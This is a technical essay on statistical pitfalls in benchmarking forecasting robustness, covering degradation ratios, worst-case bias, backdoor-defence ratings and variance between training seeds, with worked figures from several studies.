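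The score also depends on whether errors are averaged before or after dividing. SensorFault-Bench averages the errors over all windows and then divides. The 2025 benchmark by Windmann and colleagues instead divides clean by perturbed error in each window and averages the quotients, so 1 means no loss and lower values are worse. Suppose a fault raises the error from 0.01 to 0.10 in one window and from 1.00 to 1.09 in another. The two quotients are 0.10 and 0.92, with a mean of 0.51. Dividing the total errors gives 1.01/1.19 = 0.85. Averaging the quotients lets an easy window, where even the perturbed error is small, dominate the score.

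The 2025 score then multiplied the results for all the disturbances, so that failure under any one of them would pull the total down. But very different models can have the same score. A model that scores 0.90 under each of ten disturbances gets a total of 0.35, and so does a model that is unaffected by nine of them but whose error almost triples under the tenth. Adding disturbances to the benchmark would also lower the scores, even if the models stayed the same.

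### Are accurate forecasters less robust?

Zhao and colleagues report that forecasters with lower clean error tend to be less robust, and they warn that choosing a model by clean accuracy can be worse than choosing at random. They ranked 21 forecasters by mean clean error and by median relative degradation, (*R* − 1) × 100%, over the benchmark's configurations. The Spearman rank correlation between the two rankings was −0.544 (*p* = 0.011), on a scale from −1 for opposite rankings to +1 for identical ones. Without the three foundation models, the correlation was −0.509.

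Relative degradation divides by a model's clean error, so the same increase in error gives a higher ratio to a model with low clean error. Zhao and colleagues recognize this problem and point out that N-BEATS and FEDformer gain almost the same amount of error under faults (21.1 and 23.2) but have mean ratios of 54.6 and 22.6. They use the median to limit the effect of extreme ratios, but every value in the median has still been divided by the model's clean error.

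Their table of results for the 21 models makes it possible to repeat the calculation with other measures of robustness.

| Measure of robustness | Rank correlation with clean MSE |
|---|---|
| Median relative degradation, as published | −0.54 |
| Mean of the ratios on each dataset | −0.48 |
| Mean perturbed MSE divided by mean clean MSE | −0.41 |
| Increase in MSE | +0.04 |
| Mean perturbed MSE | +0.05 |

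Across these models, perturbed error is practically unrelated to clean error, but the ratio of perturbed to clean error has a correlation of −0.41 with clean error. The negative relation therefore comes mostly from dividing by clean error to calculate the score. The same check can't be run on the medians behind the published figure, but they involve the same division.

The separate results for the four fault modes agree. Zhao and colleagues compare clean rankings with rankings under faults, and the correlations are +0.925 and +0.952 for the two mild modes and +0.032 and +0.055 for the two severe ones. In the mild modes, the faults added so little error that the rankings could hardly change. In the severe modes, clean accuracy barely predicted which model would have the lowest error, so choosing by it was about as good as choosing at random, and no worse.

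The naive forecaster ranks fourth of 21 models for robustness, although it has the highest clean error and the fourth-highest mean error under faults. It ranks above N-BEATS, which is seventh despite having the lowest clean error and about one-sixth of the naive forecaster's error under faults.

Another weakness of the median here is that half of each model's configurations come from the mild modes and half from the severe ones. For most models, the median therefore falls in the gap between two very different groups of results and depends on a few configurations at the edge of each group. This is probably why the convolutional network TCN ranks first with a mean ratio of 7.9, ahead of the recurrent networks LSTM and GRU with ratios of 1.07 and 1.14.

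The relationship between accuracy and robustness also depends on the score in other benchmarks. For the seven forecasters in the ETTh1 table above, clean error has a rank correlation of −0.32 with the ratio but +0.64 with the error under the worst fault. The sign again changes with the score, although seven models are too few to settle how accuracy relates to robustness. In the 2025 benchmark of Windmann and colleagues, DLinear had the lowest clean error of nine models and the worst robustness score. Like the ratio, that score compares each model with its own clean error, so DLinear's result is weak evidence that accuracy itself makes a model fragile.

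### The maximum of noisy estimates

A worst-case score is the largest of several estimates, and the largest is often one that came out too high by chance. Suppose a model has the same true ratio, 1.20, in eight scenarios, and each estimate has independent, normally distributed noise with an SD of 0.04. Each estimate is right on average, but their maximum is too high by an average of 1.42 SDs, so the expected worst-case score is about 1.26. The bias grows with the number of scenarios, from 1.03 SDs with four to 1.77 with sixteen, which makes worst-case scores hard to compare between benchmarks with different numbers of scenarios.

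The bias is usually smaller in practice. If one fault is much more harmful than the rest, it will almost always have the highest estimate, so noise rarely determines which fault ranks first. Noise that all scenarios share, for example from using the same test windows, shifts every estimate together and doesn't affect which is largest. With eight equally harmful scenarios, a correlation of 0.75 between their errors halves the bias to 0.71 SDs.

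Comparing two methods doesn't necessarily remove the bias, and the maximum puts defences that spread the damage evenly at a disadvantage. Suppose an undefended model has a true ratio of 1.30 under one fault and 1.10 under the seven others, while a defended model has 1.20 under all eight. The true worst case improves by 0.10. With the same independent noise as before, the undefended model's score has almost no bias and the defended model's score is too high by 0.057, so the measured improvement averages only 0.043.

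More test windows and more fault draws reduce the noise and therefore the bias. A benchmark can also use one set of draws to find the worst scenario and a fresh set to measure it. The second estimate has no upward bias for the chosen scenario, but that scenario may not be the true worst one, which makes the result slightly too low as an estimate of the maximum.

With several training runs, the order of averaging and taking the maximum again matters. Averaging each scenario over the runs and then taking the maximum gives the error under the fault that is worst on average. Taking each run's maximum and then averaging gives the expected worst case for a single trained model, which is closer to what an operator installs. The second figure is never lower than the first. Part of the gap is real, because different runs can have different weaknesses, and part is bias from noise in the evaluation.

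### Combining clean and triggered error

For a backdoor defence, a higher error on triggered inputs means a forecast further from the attacker's pattern. But Nguyen and colleagues noticed "false wins", in which the triggered error rises mainly because the defence has made the model worse at forecasting in general. Their Forecasting Defense Effectiveness Rating (FDER) is meant to catch these:

FDER = ½ [1 + max(0, 1 − *T₀*/*T*) − max(0, 1 − *C₀*/*C*)].

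*T₀* and *C₀* are the undefended model's triggered and clean MAE, and *T* and *C* are the defended model's. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5.

On the Weather dataset, for example, with the forecaster TimesNet and a fixed random trigger (the Random attack), the filter TED++ raised the triggered error from 12.7 to 32.2, which looks like strong protection. But it also raised the clean error from 16.7 to 30.8, and its FDER is only 0.573. NAD, which repairs a trained model using a small set of clean data, reached a triggered error of only 17.1 but raised the clean error much less, to 18.5. Its FDER is 0.579. FDER thus correctly ranks TED++ slightly below NAD, but it still ranks TED++ above no defence, even though TED++ nearly doubles the clean error.

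The main results for TimeGuard on PEMS03 show that an FDER also depends on the order of averaging. Under the Random attack, the average triggered error over three forecasters rose from 17.772 to 104.677 and the average clean error from 17.634 to 17.928. The formula gives

½ [1 + (1 − 17.772/104.677) − (1 − 17.634/17.928)] = ½ (1 + 0.830 − 0.016) = 0.907.

The reported value is 0.868. The results for the individual forecasters, in the appendix, explain the gap.

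| Forecaster | Triggered MAE, undefended | Triggered MAE, TimeGuard | Clean MAE, undefended | Clean MAE, TimeGuard | FDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEDformer | 14.959 | 100.436 | 16.286 | 16.607 | 0.916 |
| SimpleTM | 19.007 | 173.700 | 17.510 | 17.489 | 0.945 |
| TimesNet | 19.351 | 39.894 | 19.104 | 19.687 | 0.743 |

TimeGuard's reported FDER of 0.868 is the mean of its scores on the three forecasters, so Nguyen and colleagues calculated an FDER for each forecaster and then averaged. This order is better because averaging the errors first hides the weaker result on TimesNet behind SimpleTM's very large triggered error. The order matters even more for the rival defence PDB, whose reported FDER is 0.693 but would be 0.811 if calculated from averaged errors. TimeGuard leads PDB by 0.175 when the FDERs are averaged and by 0.096 when the errors are averaged first.

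In other cases the order of averaging changes the ranking. On Weather, under the FreqBack-TSF attack, the defence ESTI has the second-highest average triggered error of eleven defences but ranks sixth by reported FDER. An FDER calculated from the averaged errors would put it third, so most of its fall comes from the averaging, not the penalty for clean error. ESTI worked very well on SimpleTM and badly on the other two forecasters.

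The two maxima in the formula discard information by replacing negative values with zero. On FEDformer, ESTI lowered the triggered error from 9.4 to 5.2, so the model followed the attacker's pattern more closely than it had without a defence. The FDER was still 0.500, because a strengthened backdoor gets the same rating as an unchanged one. Lower clean error doesn't raise the rating either. Removing negative values also biases the rating. If a defence has no real effect and the relative changes in triggered and clean error vary by chance with SDs of 10% and 2%, its average FDER will be about 0.52 rather than 0.50.

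A more basic limitation is that neither the triggered error nor the FDER measures whether the forecast on a triggered input is correct. A perfect forecast's triggered error is the distance between the attacker's pattern and the true future. A wildly wrong forecast could be much further from the pattern and so get a higher rating. To detect this, a benchmark must also compare forecasts on triggered inputs with the true future.

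### Which scores to report

A fault benchmark should report clean error, perturbed error and the degradation ratio for both the undefended baseline and the defended model. Reporting only the difference between the two is not enough, because a defence can greatly improve on a poor baseline and still forecast badly. The benchmark should also give the full results for each scenario in a table or appendix, so that readers can calculate the mean, the maximum or an average weighted by the faults they expect. A paper that averages ratios over datasets should average their logarithms, so that one dataset with a tiny clean error does not dominate.

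Benchmark authors should choose one score to rank by before the first run. For choosing a model to install, perturbed error with a stated limit on how much clean error may rise is a better score than the ratio. The ratio then helps explain the result. If it improves while perturbed error gets worse, the defence has not made forecasts under faults more accurate.

For backdoors, the corresponding measures are the error on clean inputs, the distance between the forecast and the attacker's pattern on triggered inputs, and the error against the true future on those same triggered inputs, all reported separately for each architecture. A paper can also report an FDER if it states how it was averaged.

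## Measuring how much results change between training runs

How much a method's score changes from one run to the next depends on what the benchmark repeats. Retraining with the same settings, repeating the whole search for settings, and redrawing the faults for a trained model give three different standard deviations. A paper may report any of these as variation between seeds.

### Sources of variation and how to separate them

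Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate and network width. In most benchmarks, researchers train models with several different settings and keep the settings that give the lowest validation error.

| Source | What changes | Repetition that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights and data order | Where training starts and which examples come first | Retrain with the same settings and a new seed |
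| Hardware and software | Rounding, and the order in which the machine adds numbers | Retrain with the same seed on another machine |
| Hyperparameter search | Which settings the search tries and keeps | Repeat the whole search |
| Perturbation draws | Severity, channels and positions of the faults | Redraw the faults for the same trained model |
| Test windows | Which windows enter the score | Redraw the windows for the same trained model |
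| Test period | The season, demand and events in the test data | Test on another stretch of time |

A trained model can produce different forecasts on different hardware. In *HopFormer*, Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2026) required every reloaded model to reproduce its validation forecasts before they used the test data. One forecaster failed this check on different hardware, so they reran its entire search.

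The first two sources do not have separate variances that can be added together. *Measuring deep learning performance* (Coakley and Gundersen, 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which changing a single weight by the smallest amount the computer can represent led to substantially different trained models. Initial weights, data order and low-level rounding all had effects of similar size. Training seems to amplify any small difference, so controlling one source while the others vary removes little of the variation. The simplest approach is to treat all three as a single variance term for training.

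The score of a trained model can then be written as

score = μ + search + training + draw + match,

where μ is the method's long-run average. The draw term is the effect of a particular set of test windows and faults on all models alike, and the match term is how well that set happens to suit this one model. Suppose a benchmark runs *u* searches, trains *v* models with the settings from each, and evaluates all of them on the same *w* sets of draws. If the four terms are independent, the variance of the average score is

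σ²(search)/*u* + σ²(training)/(*uv*) + σ²(draw)/*w* + σ²(match)/(*uvw*).

Three kinds of repetition estimate the terms.

| Repeat | Keep fixed | Variance between the results estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Draws of windows and faults | The trained model | σ²(draw) + σ²(match) |
| Training | The settings and the draws | σ²(training) + σ²(match) |
| Search and training | The draws | σ²(search) + σ²(training) + σ²(match) |

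Subtracting the second row from the third gives an estimate of the search term, which can be negative when there are only a few runs. Separating the draw term from the match term requires evaluating several models on the same draws, because only the draw term shifts all the models' results together. The draw term also cancels when two methods are compared on the same draws.

The formula shows which repetitions reduce the SE most. Suppose the SDs are 0.05 for search, 0.03 for training, 0.04 for draws and 0.01 for match. With one search followed by ten training runs on one set of draws, the average has an SE of 0.065. Five searches with one training run each, on the same single set of draws, reduce it to 0.048. Evaluating those five models on five sets of draws reduces it to 0.032. The ten training runs give the largest SE because they all use the settings from one search and the faults from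 one set of draws.

Windmann and colleagues redrew the windows and faults for their finished models. They also repeated the search and training twice with the draws fixed. The table compares the average changes in the degradation ratio from the original run. The changes for the repeated searches were calculated from the results for each seed.

| Dataset | Redrawing windows and faults | Repeating search and training |
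|---|---|---|
| Beijing air quality | 0.037 | 0.238 (0.033 without PatchTST) |
| Wind turbine | 0.011 | 0.055 |
| ETTh1 | 0.004 | 0.011 |
| Traffic | 0.008 | 0.046 |

The comparison is rough because the first column covers seven forecasters and the second covers only the five that need training. On the last three datasets, repeating the search and training still changed the ratio three to six times as much as redrawing the test did. On the Beijing data, both changed it by about the same amount, except for one architecture discussed below.

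Repeating the full search is more informative but takes more compute. The two reruns took 1,343 GPU-hours together, whereas evaluating all the selected models once takes about 17. Each search trains up to 40 candidates, so retraining only the selected model would take roughly a fortieth of the compute, but it would not measure the variation due to the search.

None of these repetitions measures how much the results depend on the choice of test period. Measuring that requires a second test period, or at least separate results for different parts of the first.

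### A hundred training runs per forecaster

Three or five runs give only a rough idea of how a method's scores are distributed. Coakley and Gundersen trained each combination of model, dataset and forecast horizon 100 times. The models were the linear model NLinear, TSMixer, and two attention-based models, Autoformer and iTransformer. Each used 96 steps of history to forecast 96, 192, 336 or 720 steps ahead on Weather, Traffic and the four ETT datasets. Two of the 96 combinations needed too much memory, which left 94. For comparison, they also trained 28 combinations of image classifier and dataset 100 times each.

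Only the seed changed between runs, which changed the initial weights and the order of the data. The settings, data splits, software and type of hardware stayed the same, so the results measure only the training term. The forecasting score was MAE on clean data.

The Shapiro–Wilk test rejected a normal distribution for 59 of the 94 sets of forecasting results. With 100 runs, the test detects even deviations too small to matter, so Coakley and Gundersen also checked the test statistic *W*, which is close to 1 for normal data. *W* was below 0.95, their threshold for a substantial deviation, in 37 of the 94 forecasting sets and 2 of the 28 image sets.

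Most of the outliers among the forecasting results were runs with unusually high errors. Coakley and Gundersen counted a run as an outlier if its error was more than 1.5 times the interquartile range above the upper quartile or below the lower quartile.

| | Unusually bad runs per 100 | Unusually good runs per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | 2.83 | 0.36 |
| Image classifiers trained from scratch | 1.0 | 0.86 |

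In samples of 100 runs from a normal distribution, an average of about 0.5 runs would cross each limit by chance. The forecasters had about five times that many bad runs, but no more good runs than expected.

The count measures how often bad runs occur but not how bad they are. NLinear had the most bad runs, even though its overall spread was competitive. When most runs have nearly the same error, a run that is only slightly worse can cross the limit. The 94 sets of runs are related, since four of the six datasets come from two electricity transformers, so the averages are less certain than one might expect from 9,400 runs.

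If an average of 2.83% of runs are unusually bad, a test with only a few seeds will probably include none of them. The chance that *n* independent runs include no unusually bad run is (1 − 0.0283)ⁿ.

| Seeds | Chance of missing every bad run |
|---|---|
| 3 | 92% |
| 5 | 87% |
| 10 | 75% |
| 25 | 49% |
| 50 | 24% |
| 100 | 6% |

These figures apply to a forecaster with exactly the average rate of bad runs. Rates differ between forecasters, and the average chance of a miss is somewhat higher than the table shows because forecasters with few bad runs raise it more than those with many lower it. A benchmark with three or even ten seeds can estimate a typical score, but it can't rule out occasional failures.

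### How architecture and early stopping affect the spread

Coakley and Gundersen also tracked the four forecasters through training on ETTh1 at a horizon of 96. They turned off early stopping, which normally ends training once the validation error stops improving. The range in the table is the highest MAE among the 100 runs minus the lowest. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Forecaster | Epoch with lowest mean MAE | Mean | Range | Last epoch | Mean | Range |
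|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoformer | 1 | 0.459 | 0.088 | 10 | 0.511 | 0.269 |
| iTransformer | 4 | 0.405 | 0.0042 | 10 | 0.405 | 0.0045 |
| NLinear | 9 | 0.392 | 0.0010 | 10 | 0.392 | 0.0008 |
| TSMixer | 40 | 0.392 | 0.0041 | 100 | 0.394 | 0.0057 |

After ten epochs, Autoformer's range was more than half its mean error and sixty times iTransformer's range. Stopping every run after the first epoch would have cut Autoformer's range by two-thirds, to 0.088, and lowered its mean error by 10%. Autoformer would still have been unstable, because that range is 19% of the lower mean error. For the other three models, stopping at the best epoch made little difference. In practice, early stopping picks an epoch for each run separately, so the actual benefit may differ.

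A benchmark should use the same stopping rule for a defence and its baseline. If one trains for a fixed number of epochs and the other stops early, part of the difference in how much their results vary between training runs will come from the stopping rule.

Attention-based forecasters have a reputation for instability. *Unveiling the limitations of transformer models in time series forecasting* (2026) reports that their results vary significantly more than those of simple linear models. Its SDs cover changes in both the initial weights and the data splits, so they combine variation from training with variation from the data. In Coakley and Gundersen's results, the smaller of two models had the smaller range in 111 of 138 comparisons, mostly because of the largest model, Autoformer, and the smallest, NLinear. When iTransformer and TSMixer were compared, each had the smaller range about half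 the time. iTransformer's small range on ETTh1 also shows that attention alone does not make a forecaster unstable, so a benchmark has to measure the spread of each architecture it tests.

The spread between seeds can also exceed the difference between methods. Coakley and Gundersen cite a 2023 study by Gundersen and three colleagues that tested the forecasters N-BEATS and DeepAR on exchange-rate data. Changing one model's seed altered its performance more than switching to the other model did. A comparison using one run of each model could therefore have favoured either.

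Ranges from different studies are not directly comparable, because a range tends to grow with the number of runs. For a normal distribution, the expected range is 1.7 standard deviations (SDs) with three runs, 3.1 with ten and 5.0 with a hundred. A range of 0.10 over three runs therefore suggests a much larger SD than the same range over a hundred.

### Why robustness can vary more than clean error

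Windmann and colleagues trained three PatchTST models to forecast Beijing air quality. The models' clean MSE stayed between 0.330 and 0.338, but their degradation ratios were 1.376, 3.460 and 1.347, and PatchTST ranked fifth, last and fourth for robustness among the seven forecasters. The second model would have been an unusually easy baseline for a defence to beat.

The hyperparameter search explains much of this variation. In the run with the ratio of 3.460, 14 candidate configurations had a validation loss on clean data within 3% of the best. Windmann and colleagues tested all 14 under the eight faults.

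| Configurations | Number | Mean clean MSE | Mean ratio | Lowest and highest ratio | Most damaging fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width 128, learning rate 0.001 | 4 | 0.340 | 2.39 | 1.74 to 3.46 | Single spike |
| All others | 10 | 0.336 | 1.33 | 1.28 to 1.40 | Added noise |

The configuration with the lowest validation loss came from the first group and had the worst ratio of all 14. The second-best configuration had a validation loss only 0.72% higher and a ratio of 1.33. In the other two runs, the search selected a width of 16 and a learning rate of 0.0005, and noise was again the most damaging fault.

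Across the 14 configurations, the SD of the clean test MSE is 1.6% of its mean, and the SD of the ratio is 38% of its mean. The models have nearly the same clean validation loss, so the search picks among them almost arbitrarily, and that choice determines how the forecaster reacts to a spike. If each search picked one of the 14 at random, it would pick one of the four fragile configurations 29% of the time, and three searches would miss all four 36% of the time.

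The comparison doesn't prove that width and learning rate cause the fragility, because it covers one dataset and one seed, and other settings also differed between the configurations. Width alone can't be the cause, since a configuration with a width of 128 and a lower learning rate had a ratio of 1.36. The ratios of the four fragile models also vary widely, which could be due to their other settings or their random initial weights. Retraining each configuration with several seeds would separate these two effects.

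Researchers can run the same check without further training on any benchmark that saves its candidate models. They evaluate every configuration whose validation loss is close to the winner's and report the spread of robustness scores. They should still keep the winner chosen by the original rule, because switching to a more robust candidate after seeing these scores would mean selecting on the test results.

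### How typical the PatchTST case is

Most results in SensorFault-Bench were far more stable. The table shows the range of the degradation ratio across the three runs of search and training.

| Dataset | DLinear | GRU | ModernTCN | TSMixer | PatchTST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing air quality | 0.017 | 0.059 | 0.076 | 0.045 | **2.113** |
| Wind turbine | 0.037 | 0.018 | 0.033 | **0.342** | 0.027 |
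| ETTh1 | 0.004 | 0.028 | 0.004 | 0.017 | 0.025 |
| Traffic | below 0.001 | 0.097 | 0.041 | 0.021 | 0.118 |

Of the 20 ranges, 18 are 0.118 or less. Error under the worst fault usually varied only a little more than clean error, with a median range over the three runs of 2.6% of the mean, compared with 1.8% for clean error. The danger is an occasional very large difference between runs, which can't be predicted from clean error.

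The other large range is TSMixer's on the wind-turbine data, where its three training runs gave ratios of 1.256, 1.127 and 1.469. These rank it fifth, second and last among the seven forecasters. The most robust of the three models had the highest clean error and the least robust had the lowest, so choosing the run by clean error would have meant installing the least robust model.

On each of the four datasets, the same forecaster had the lowest clean error in all three runs. The forecasters with the lowest error under the worst fault and the lowest ratio also stayed the same. This is good evidence for large leads, such as GRU's on ETTh1, where its ratio was at least 0.08 lower than every other forecaster's in each run. It is weaker evidence for small leads, such as DLinear's in error under the worst fault on ETTh1, where the margins were only 0.007, 0.003 and 0.005 and the forecaster in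 second place changed between runs.

ModernTCN had the lowest clean error on the wind-turbine data in all three training runs, but redrawing the test windows put DLinear ahead. With only three runs per architecture, the 18 small ranges don't rule out rare failures in those forecasters.

### Intervals that leave out retraining

Many benchmarks train each model once and calculate a confidence interval from the test windows. Windmann and colleagues do this with a bootstrap. They randomly draw 10,000 windows, with replacement, from the 10,000 tested, recalculate the score, and repeat this many times. The middle 95% of these scores form the interval.

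For GRU on ETTh1, one run gave a ratio of 1.064, with an interval from 1.059 to 1.069. The other two runs gave 1.079 and 1.092, both well outside that interval. All three used the same test windows and fault draws, so the differences come entirely from repeating the search and training. The interval is valid for a single trained model, but a reader who applies it to GRU as a method will be far too confident.

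The same comparison is possible for 21 of the published intervals, each of which has two results from other runs. On the Beijing and wind-turbine data, 2 of 20 results fell outside the original interval, compared with 11 of 22 on ETTh1 and Traffic. The intervals on the first two datasets are relatively wide because each forecast covers one target over six hours and errors vary greatly between windows. On ETTh1 and Traffic, each forecast averages over many more values, which narrows the interval but doesn't reduce the variation from retraining. For example, the interval for PatchTST's error under its worst fault on Traffic is 0.751 to 0.767, but the other runs gave 0.813 and 0.793.

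More test windows would narrow these intervals further and make the problem worse. The intervals are also too narrow to describe results on a new test period, because the bootstrap treats heavily overlapping windows as independent.

In *HopFormer*, Zhang and colleagues avoid the confusion by reporting two SDs. The first is the SD across forecast dates, after averaging the error over seeds at each date. The second is the SD across seeds, after averaging the error over dates for each seed. They measure error with MASE, which is the MAE divided by the average absolute change between training values one season apart. A season is a day for hourly data and a week for daily data.

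| Forecaster and dataset | Mean MASE | SD across dates | SD across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopFormer, electricity prices | 0.524 | 0.411 | 0.001 |
| NBEATSx, shop sales (Rossmann) | 1.137 | 0.344 | 0.708 |
| TiDE, synthetic electricity data | 3.025 | 1.272 | 3.261 |

The SD across seeds doesn't predict the SD across dates, or vice versa. Electricity prices are much harder to forecast on some days than on others, but retraining HopFormer hardly changed its average error. TiDE's error varied more across seeds than across dates. The SD across dates measures how much the difficulty of the task varies and is not the SE of the mean.

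The standard deviations (SDs) across seeds come from only three runs. For HopFormer itself, they exclude variation from the search for settings, because the second and third runs reuse the settings chosen in the first. The SensorFault-Bench reruns repeat the search. Readers therefore need to know which sources of variation each "seed SD" includes before comparing them across the two benchmarks.

### Pretrained models have no seed SD

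A foundation model used as released has one fixed set of weights, so running it again on the same inputs gives the same forecasts, apart from rounding. Zhang and colleagues mark its seed SD as not applicable rather than zero, stating that the seed SD of a single deterministic run is undefined. With only one run, the SD formula gives zero divided by zero.

A pretrained model comes from one training run, with one set of initial weights and one order of the data. Another run might have produced a model that handles frozen sensors much better or much worse. Usually only the developer can repeat the pretraining, so the size of this variation is unknown, and reporting it as zero would wrongly imply that there is none.

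Published tables can make a fixed model look stable across training runs. Windmann and colleagues list Chronos-2 with a ratio of 1.911 on Traffic under all three seeds and explain that they held the model fixed, so the three entries are a single result repeated. A reader who calculated a standard deviation from them would get zero and might conclude that Chronos-2 is more stable than PatchTST, whose entries are 1.676, 1.794 and 1.786.

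Some pretrained models give different results with different seeds even when they aren't retrained. MOIRAI produces its forecast by drawing random samples, and Zhang and colleagues use the median of 100 of them. Its SD of 0.001 on electricity prices measures only the variation from this sampling, while TimeXer's SD of 0.010 on the same data measures variation from retraining, so the two SDs don't show that MOIRAI is more stable.

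Fine-tuning, which continues training a pretrained model on new data, makes results vary with the seed again, but the seed SD measures only variation from the added training. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the small version of Chronos-Bolt directly on six datasets, the SD of its MASE ranged from less than 0.001 to 0.048. Every run started from the same pretrained weights.

Whether the missing SD matters depends on the claim. An operator deciding whether to install the released Chronos-2 needs to know how that model performs, so variation between pretraining runs is irrelevant. If the operator compares it with PatchTST, the training uncertainty comes only from PatchTST. A researcher who claims that pretraining makes forecasters less robust needs several independently pretrained models, because testing Chronos-2 on more windows and fault draws does not show how another pretraining run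 would have turned out.

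## Reporting a mean when the spread is large

Most benchmark tables reduce several training runs to a mean and a ± figure. This loses little information when the runs agree, but when they disagree, the same two numbers can result from a steady effect, a rare failure or chance.

### What ± can mean

Suppose a paper reports that a defence lowers the degradation ratio by 0.42 ± 0.15. The 0.15 could be the SD of the runs, the SE of their mean, half the width of a 95% confidence interval, or half the distance between the best and worst runs. For each interpretation, the table gives the 95% interval for the average reduction over all seeds. The last row uses an SD estimated from the range, assuming normally distributed scores.

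| What 0.15 stands for | 95% interval, 3 runs | 95% interval, 10 runs |
|---|---|---|
| SD | 0.05 to 0.79 | 0.31 to 0.53 |
| SE | −0.23 to 1.07 | 0.08 to 0.76 |
| Half-width of a 95% interval | 0.27 to 0.57 | 0.27 to 0.57 |
| Half the range | −0.02 to 0.86 | 0.35 to 0.49 |

With three runs, the defence almost certainly helps if 0.15 is the half-width of an interval, but it may do harm if 0.15 is the SE. With ten runs, every interpretation of 0.15 supports some benefit, though the size of that benefit is very uncertain if 0.15 is the SE. Readers therefore need to know both the number of runs and what the symbol means.

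Some papers report a 95% interval as the mean ± 1.96 SE, regardless of the number of runs. The 1.96 multiplier is correct only for large samples. With three runs from a normal distribution, this interval contains the true mean only 81% of the time, and the mean ± 1 SE contains it 58% of the time.

### A mean that one run decides

The ensemble defence in SensorFault-Bench shows how uninformative a mean over three seeds can be. On the Beijing air-quality data, Windmann and colleagues found that the defence changed the degradation ratio, averaged over five architectures, by 0.007, −0.422 and 0.092 in three runs of search and training. Negative changes are improvements, so the defence helped in only one run, but the mean change of −0.108 looks like a useful gain.

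The SD is 0.276, so the SE is 0.276/√3 = 0.159. With three runs, the multiplier from the *t*-distribution is 4.30, and the 95% interval goes from −0.79 to 0.58. The true average effect could be a large improvement or a large deterioration, and two of the three runs had the opposite sign to the mean. If the mean and SD stayed the same, it would take 28 runs for the interval to exclude zero. That number is rough because three runs give only an imprecise estimate of the SD, with a 95% interval of 0.14 to 1.73 assuming normal scores.

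The results for each architecture explain the spread.

| Architecture | First run | Second run | Third run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear | −0.019 | −0.006 | −0.015 |
| GRU | 0.008 | 0.006 | −0.001 |
| ModernTCN | 0.016 | −0.036 | −0.098 |
| TSMixer | 0.040 | −0.001 | 0.009 |
| PatchTST | −0.008 | **−2.075** | **0.563** |

PatchTST's ensembles had ratios of 1.368, 1.385 and 1.910 in the three runs. The first two are almost the same, and the second run showed a gain of 2.075 because its ensemble was compared with the fragile undefended model described in the previous section. In the third run, the undefended model was sound and the ensemble was fragile. For the other four architectures, the average changes are 0.011, −0.009 and −0.026, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.04, so there is no clear effect.

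One unstable architecture can also hide a consistent effect in the others. Fault augmentation changed the ratio on the same data by −0.039, −0.218 and 0.009, which looks equally inconclusive. Windmann and colleagues recalculated the averages without PatchTST and got −0.033, −0.018 and −0.029. These give an interval from −0.05 to −0.01, which is fair evidence of a small benefit for those four architectures. But excluding an architecture after seeing its results can also be a way to remove inconvenient evidence, so researchers should report the averages both with and without it.

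Three runs can be enough when the spread is small. The same ensembles lowered clean MSE by 0.009, 0.010 and 0.012, and the interval for the change, −0.014 to −0.007, is well below zero. So a benchmark can have enough seeds to show that a defence improves accuracy on clean data but far too few to show that it improves robustness.

### Intervals that include impossible values

PatchTST's three undefended ratios (1.376, 3.460 and 1.347) have a mean of 2.06, an SD of 1.21 and a 95% *t*-interval from −0.95 to 5.07, even though a degradation ratio can't be negative. The formula fails here because it makes the interval symmetric about the mean, whereas two of the runs lie close together and the third lies far above them. The mean also describes a typical model poorly, since no run came near 2.06.

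Taking logarithms before averaging solves part of the problem. The mean of the three logarithms, converted back, is 1.86, and the interval becomes 0.49 to 7.08. All values in the interval are now possible, but it is still too wide to be useful, and narrowing it would require more runs.

Published tables also contain mean ± SD ranges that include impossible values. *Entropy Guided Dynamic Patch Segmentation for Time Series Transformers* reports a variance ratio of 0.052 ± 0.08 on the Weather dataset. One SD below that mean is negative, which a ratio of variances can't be. The ± here apparently describes the spread over 500 test samples, although elsewhere in the paper it is the SD over seeds.

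### Summaries for skewed results

The ensemble's 15 changes on the Beijing data, from five architectures with three runs each, show what information each alternative to the mean keeps and loses. Because the 15 values are not independent, the summaries describe only these results and don't estimate how the ensemble would perform elsewhere.

| Summary | Result for the ensemble | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
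| Plot or list every run | 13 changes between −0.098 and 0.040, and two at −2.075 and 0.563 | Takes space and gives no single number to rank by |
| Mean | −0.108 | One run can decide it |
| Median | −0.001 | Ignores rare failures |
| Trimmed mean, without the three highest and three lowest | −0.003 | Discards the failures on purpose |
| Mean on a log scale | Ratio 4% lower | Gives large failures less weight than they have in practice |
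| 10th and 90th percentiles | −0.07 and 0.03 | Needs many runs |
| Share of runs made worse by more than 0.1 | 1 in 15 | Needs a threshold chosen in advance |

A plot of every run should come first, because it requires no further computation and makes the two extreme changes obvious. With ten runs or fewer, a paper can print all the values in an appendix so that readers can calculate any other summary themselves.

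The median describes a typical run well, but for normally distributed scores it needs about 57% more runs than the mean to reach the same precision. A confidence interval for the median doesn't require a normal distribution. The range from the lowest to the highest of *n* independent runs contains the true median with probability 1 − 2(½)ⁿ, which is 75% for three runs and 97% for six. With three runs, a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest values equals the median.

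Percentiles describe the tail directly, but a small sample rarely includes runs from it. A 95% chance of getting at least one run worse than the true 90th percentile requires 29 runs, and the 95th percentile requires 59. Estimating the tail as the mean plus two SDs needs fewer runs but can give a different answer. Coakley and Gundersen cite an earlier study of classical classifiers in which the top three models differed with 94% probability between ranking by the mean plus two SDs and ranking by the actual 97.5% quantile.

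A benchmark needs a definition of failure before it can count failed runs. Coakley and Gundersen's limits, based on the interquartile range, suit tasks with different error measures but are less suitable for comparing defences, because each method's limit depends on its own spread. If a third of a defence's runs failed, the upper quartile would itself be a failed run, and the limit might be so high that no run crossed it. A fixed threshold, such as a ratio above 2, applies the same standard to every defence. The count still needs an interval, because the true failure rate could be as high as 26% (a one-sided 95% limit) even if none of ten runs failed.

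### When the mean is the right summary

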